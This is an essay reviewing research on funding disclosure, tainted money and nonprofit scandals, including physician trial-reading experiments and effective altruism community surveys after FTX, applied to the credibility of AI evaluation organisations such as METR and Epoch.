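Readers of AI evaluations may find it harder to correct for bias than the estimators did, who knew which way their adviser's pay pushed the advice and still didn't correct for it properly. Someone who reads that an evaluator's donor owns shares in an AI company has to guess both the size and the direction of any bias, since the same donor may fear AI and profit from it. METR has promised to disclose such conflicts in its assessments, but readers still won't know how much to discount the findings.

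Cain expects disclosure to help people who know from experience how much to discount a conflicted source's claims, such as institutional investors and seasoned lawyers. A government institute that runs its own tests of AI models would have a similar advantage. Newspaper readers would lack it, so for them it is better to remove a conflict than to disclose it.

### Doctors who read the same trial

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested whether a funder's name changes how experts read a result. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to about 500 American internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 replied. The trials varied at random in rigor. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency,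 and some named no funder.

The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but the funder also affected their willingness to prescribe. According to MDedge, a medical news site, they were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial than when the summary named no funder, and half as likely as when the NIH had paid. These figures are best read as odds. If half of the doctors would have prescribed a drug with no funder named, 32% lower odds would reduce that to about 40%.

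Doctors were 36% less willing to prescribe a drug when its trial used weak methods rather than middling ones. Naming a company as the funder reduced their willingness almost as much. They marked down company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the methods were strong or weak, so companies got little credit for funding excellent research. Doctors had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician.

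Whether the doctors were unfair depends on why companies get more favourable results. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and that independent trials give favourable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable trial then has a 75% chance of working. Now suppose company trials give favourable results for 92% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, which would produce roughly the gap that the Cochrane review of drug trials found. The chance falls to about 61%. That roughly halves the odds that the drug works, which is close to how much the doctors marked down company trials compared with NIH trials. But if companies get better results only because they test more promising drugs, the doctors had no reason to mark their trials down.

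Later experiments have not clearly confirmed the effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* compared three groups of general practitioners and found no evidence that this information greatly affected their confidence in the conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* reports a similar test with Dutch psychiatrists and an imaginary antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant the psychiatrists thought the trial was, but they were more critical when its result was positive, regardless of who funded it.

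Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who received visits from drug company representatives or money from the companies found it more credible. The researchers saw a "striking discrepancy" between the psychiatrists' attitudes to the industry and their failure to react to the disclosure. People who say in a poll that they would distrust company-funded research may not distrust it when they read it.

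Researchers could use Kesselheim's design to study AI evaluators by giving every reader the same safety report and varying only whether a government, an AI company or a foundation with AI shares had paid for it. If half of the readers trust the report when a government pays, detecting a drop to 40% would take about 390 readers for each version. A polling company could easily find that many members of the public, but it would struggle to find that many officials who work on AI, whose opinion matters more to an evaluator.

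### Money with a bad history

In the disclosure experiments, people judged advice or research. Other psychologists have studied how people judge the gift or the donor.

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments in which people rated acts with both charitable and personal benefits below similar acts with no charitable benefit. In one experiment, people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace because he wanted her to like him. They thought worse of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked in a coffee shop, though his help at the shelter did more good.

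The researchers could also make the effect disappear. In another experiment, people read about a campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half of its profits from certain products to fight disease. They rated Gap poorly when reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly when also asked to consider that it did not have to give anything, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*.

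These results are most relevant to donors who own AI shares, because the gifts were tainted by self-interest rather than crime. They suggest that an early Anthropic investor who pays for safety research could attract more criticism than one who spends the money on himself. That would be bad for the field if it put donors off. However, the participants were judging the giver's morals, and a donor's generosity doesn't show whether the research is accurate. An evaluator could win sympathy by pointing out that its donors could have kept their money, but this would not reduce its conflict of interest.

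Stellar and Willer (2014), in *The Corruption of Value*, studied people who stood to receive tainted money. They offered students a raffle with a $50 prize. Some learned that the money was connected with Wal-Mart and read about a lawsuit against the company. Those students filled out fewer raffle tickets and thought the money would buy less. The second result surprised Stellar (The Stanford Daily, *Study shows morality affects perception of money*).

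Stellar and Willer suspected that people avoid tainted money because it threatens their view of themselves as moral. They tested this online with 140 adults, after first changing how moral some of them felt. People who work to prevent a catastrophe have good reason to feel moral. If the explanation is right, an organisation that is confident of its own goodness may worry too little about where a gift came from.

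Experiments with small prizes can show that people feel distaste for tainted money, but they are a poor guide to how often that distaste would stop anyone from taking a large gift. Participants lose little by passing up a few tickets for a $50 prize, but a laboratory director who turns down $5 million may have to dismiss staff. At MIT, the desire for Epstein's money clearly outweighed any distaste.

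In later experiments with cash, people said they would want money less if it had a bad history. They also said they would donate stolen money, as if a good use could make up for the theft. This is a concern for charities because they would receive such donations.

### When the charity itself is at fault

People seem to hold nonprofits to a higher standard than companies. Hornsey, Mangan and colleagues (2020), in *The moral disillusionment model of organisational transgressions*, found that consumers reacted more negatively to an ethical violation by a nonprofit than to the same violation by a business. They argue that people trust nonprofits because they see them as "purveyors of good", and so are more disillusioned when one behaves badly.

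If this applies to AI, Epoch would have lost more trust by failing to tell mathematicians that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath than a commercial test maker would have lost for the same failure, because Epoch would have started with more. That is one drawback of the nonprofit form for an evaluator, since much of its appeal is that people expect nonprofits to be more honest than companies.

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on such scandals, including findings on donations, trust, apologies and governance. The scandals studied are often much worse than taking money from the wrong person. Oxfam's, for example, involved the sexual exploitation of women by its own staff. A laboratory that accepted FTX's money in good faith did nothing comparable, so a fall in donations to Oxfam would be a poor guide to what that laboratory should expect. The comparison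 is closer for a laboratory that knew of a donor's crimes and hid his gifts, as MIT did.

ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarises a study of volunteers' reactions to scandals. The perceived seriousness of the wrongdoing affected volunteers' willingness to donate, but had no significant effect on their willingness to volunteer. Perhaps people find it easier to stop donating than to leave their colleagues. The study also looked at how volunteers reason about a scandal, including moral rationalisation (deciding that the conduct wasn't so bad) and moral decoupling (judging someone's morals separately from their work).

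A charity like Oxfam depends on a large number of ordinary donors. Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving, so it could lose the goodwill of nearly all its small donors with little effect on its finances, but would be in serious trouble if Coefficient's staff lost faith in it. For most nonprofit AI research organisations, then, the opinions that matter after a scandal are those of a few funders, potential recruits, and the governments and companies that use their work.

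### People in effective altruism after FTX

Many of those funders and researchers have some connection with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried was that movement's most famous donor. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* describes a survey of 1,312 people in the movement, taken in December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt.

On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement an average of 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 53% reported no change and 43% reported a fall, usually of one point. Half a point is a larger fall than it sounds, because very dissatisfied people mostly leave a movement, so the ratings of those who remain cover only part of the scale.

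In the survey, 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders and public figures, excluding those at FTX and Alameda. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles, while 58% had concerns about its central organisations.

The survey also provides some evidence on whether a scandal reduces trust in other organisations. Respondents rated their trust in Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Large majorities tended to trust all three, but Open Philanthropy was trusted most and the Centre least. The Centre was part of Effective Ventures, two of whose trustees helped to run or advise Bankman-Fried's foundation, while Open Philanthropy was funded from a different fortune. The ranking fits the idea that closeness to FTX reduced trust, but Rethink Priorities had no trust ratings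 from before the collapse, so the Centre may already have been the least trusted.

People who gave higher priority to risks from AI and similar causes were less concerned about the FTX crisis and trusted the organisations more. This is good news for AI safety groups, which recruit many of their staff from this group. But these attitudes may not reflect good judgment, since FTX's money had favoured the same causes and their supporters had more reason to hope the damage was limited.

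The Centre for Effective Altruism had a conflict of interest, because it worked with Rethink Priorities to add these questions, which asked people in the movement how much they trusted it. There is no sign that this biased the results in the Centre's favour, and it ranked last. A bigger weakness is that the questions drew only about 37% as many respondents as that year's main survey, which 3,567 people completed. Angry people may have been more likely to answer, or may have already left the movement.

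### A year later

Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, repeated some of the questions for Rethink Priorities between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in the survey taken just after the collapse. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had also fallen. Measured trust in 80,000 Hours was lower too, but by too little to rule out no change. The results suggest that the damage lasted at least a year among those who stayed.

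In the later survey, respondents remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were at the time of answering. But people who answered both surveys had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 in 2022 and later remembered it as 6.9. Moss and his colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of a low point some weeks after the first survey, when more details had come out.

That is plausible, but people may also have misremembered. If so, they were off by half a point, about as much as the fall that the 2022 survey found by asking people to recall how they had felt before FTX collapsed. There is also evidence of a real fall in 2022 that doesn't depend on memory. That year's main survey opened before the news broke, and people who answered later were less satisfied, even when the researchers compared people who were equally involved in the movement.

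It is harder to say how much of the remaining dissatisfaction was due to FTX. By the end of 2023 the movement had also been through the fight over OpenAI's board and complaints of sexual harassment. Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason. More complained about which causes the movement favours (22%) or about its leadership (20%), though some of the complaints about leadership may have been related to FTX. When asked directly, 46% wanted the movement to change more in response to the collapse than it already had, and 26% did not.

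Many people had become quieter about their connection with the movement. In the follow-up, 31% said they still promoted its projects or ideas but had stopped using its name, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it. Only 2.5% had stopped donating. The researchers warn that the survey probably understates the damage, because people who had given up on the movement were unlikely to respond. An AI laboratory could similarly lose good applicants who never contact it.

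Large donors were apparently less troubled. Fundraisers for Effective Ventures' projects reported in 2023 that a couple of major donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few had given more to fill the gap, and most had changed little. They thought fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. Fundraisers have an incentive to understate any loss of support, but MIRI's and METR's later income is at least consistent with their account.

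### What the public had heard

Most of the public had never heard of effective altruism, so they could not have lost trust in it because of FTX. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Although 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, the researchers checked what people knew about it and estimated the real figure at 1% to 2%.

Few people who knew of effective altruism seem to have associated it with Bankman-Fried. In a survey of university students in the winter after FTX collapsed, 233 had heard of effective altruism, and 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. These questions probably missed some people, because a student could describe effective altruism as a charity movement, have first heard of it from a friend, and still have decided after FTX to stay away from it. Asking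 students directly about their doubts would have been a better test.

Surveys of American adults before and after FTX collapsed found a similar result. Those who knew of effective altruism were, if anything, slightly more positive about it afterwards. People who also knew about FTX had a much lower opinion of the movement, but there were so few of them that the size of the gap is very uncertain. They may also have already disliked the movement and remembered the scandal because it confirmed their view.

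An average across the whole population provides little information about the people an evaluator most needs to convince. Some in the movement had heard that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. A survey designed to represent all American adults would include hardly any officials, so a few hundred of them could all have changed their minds without shifting the result.
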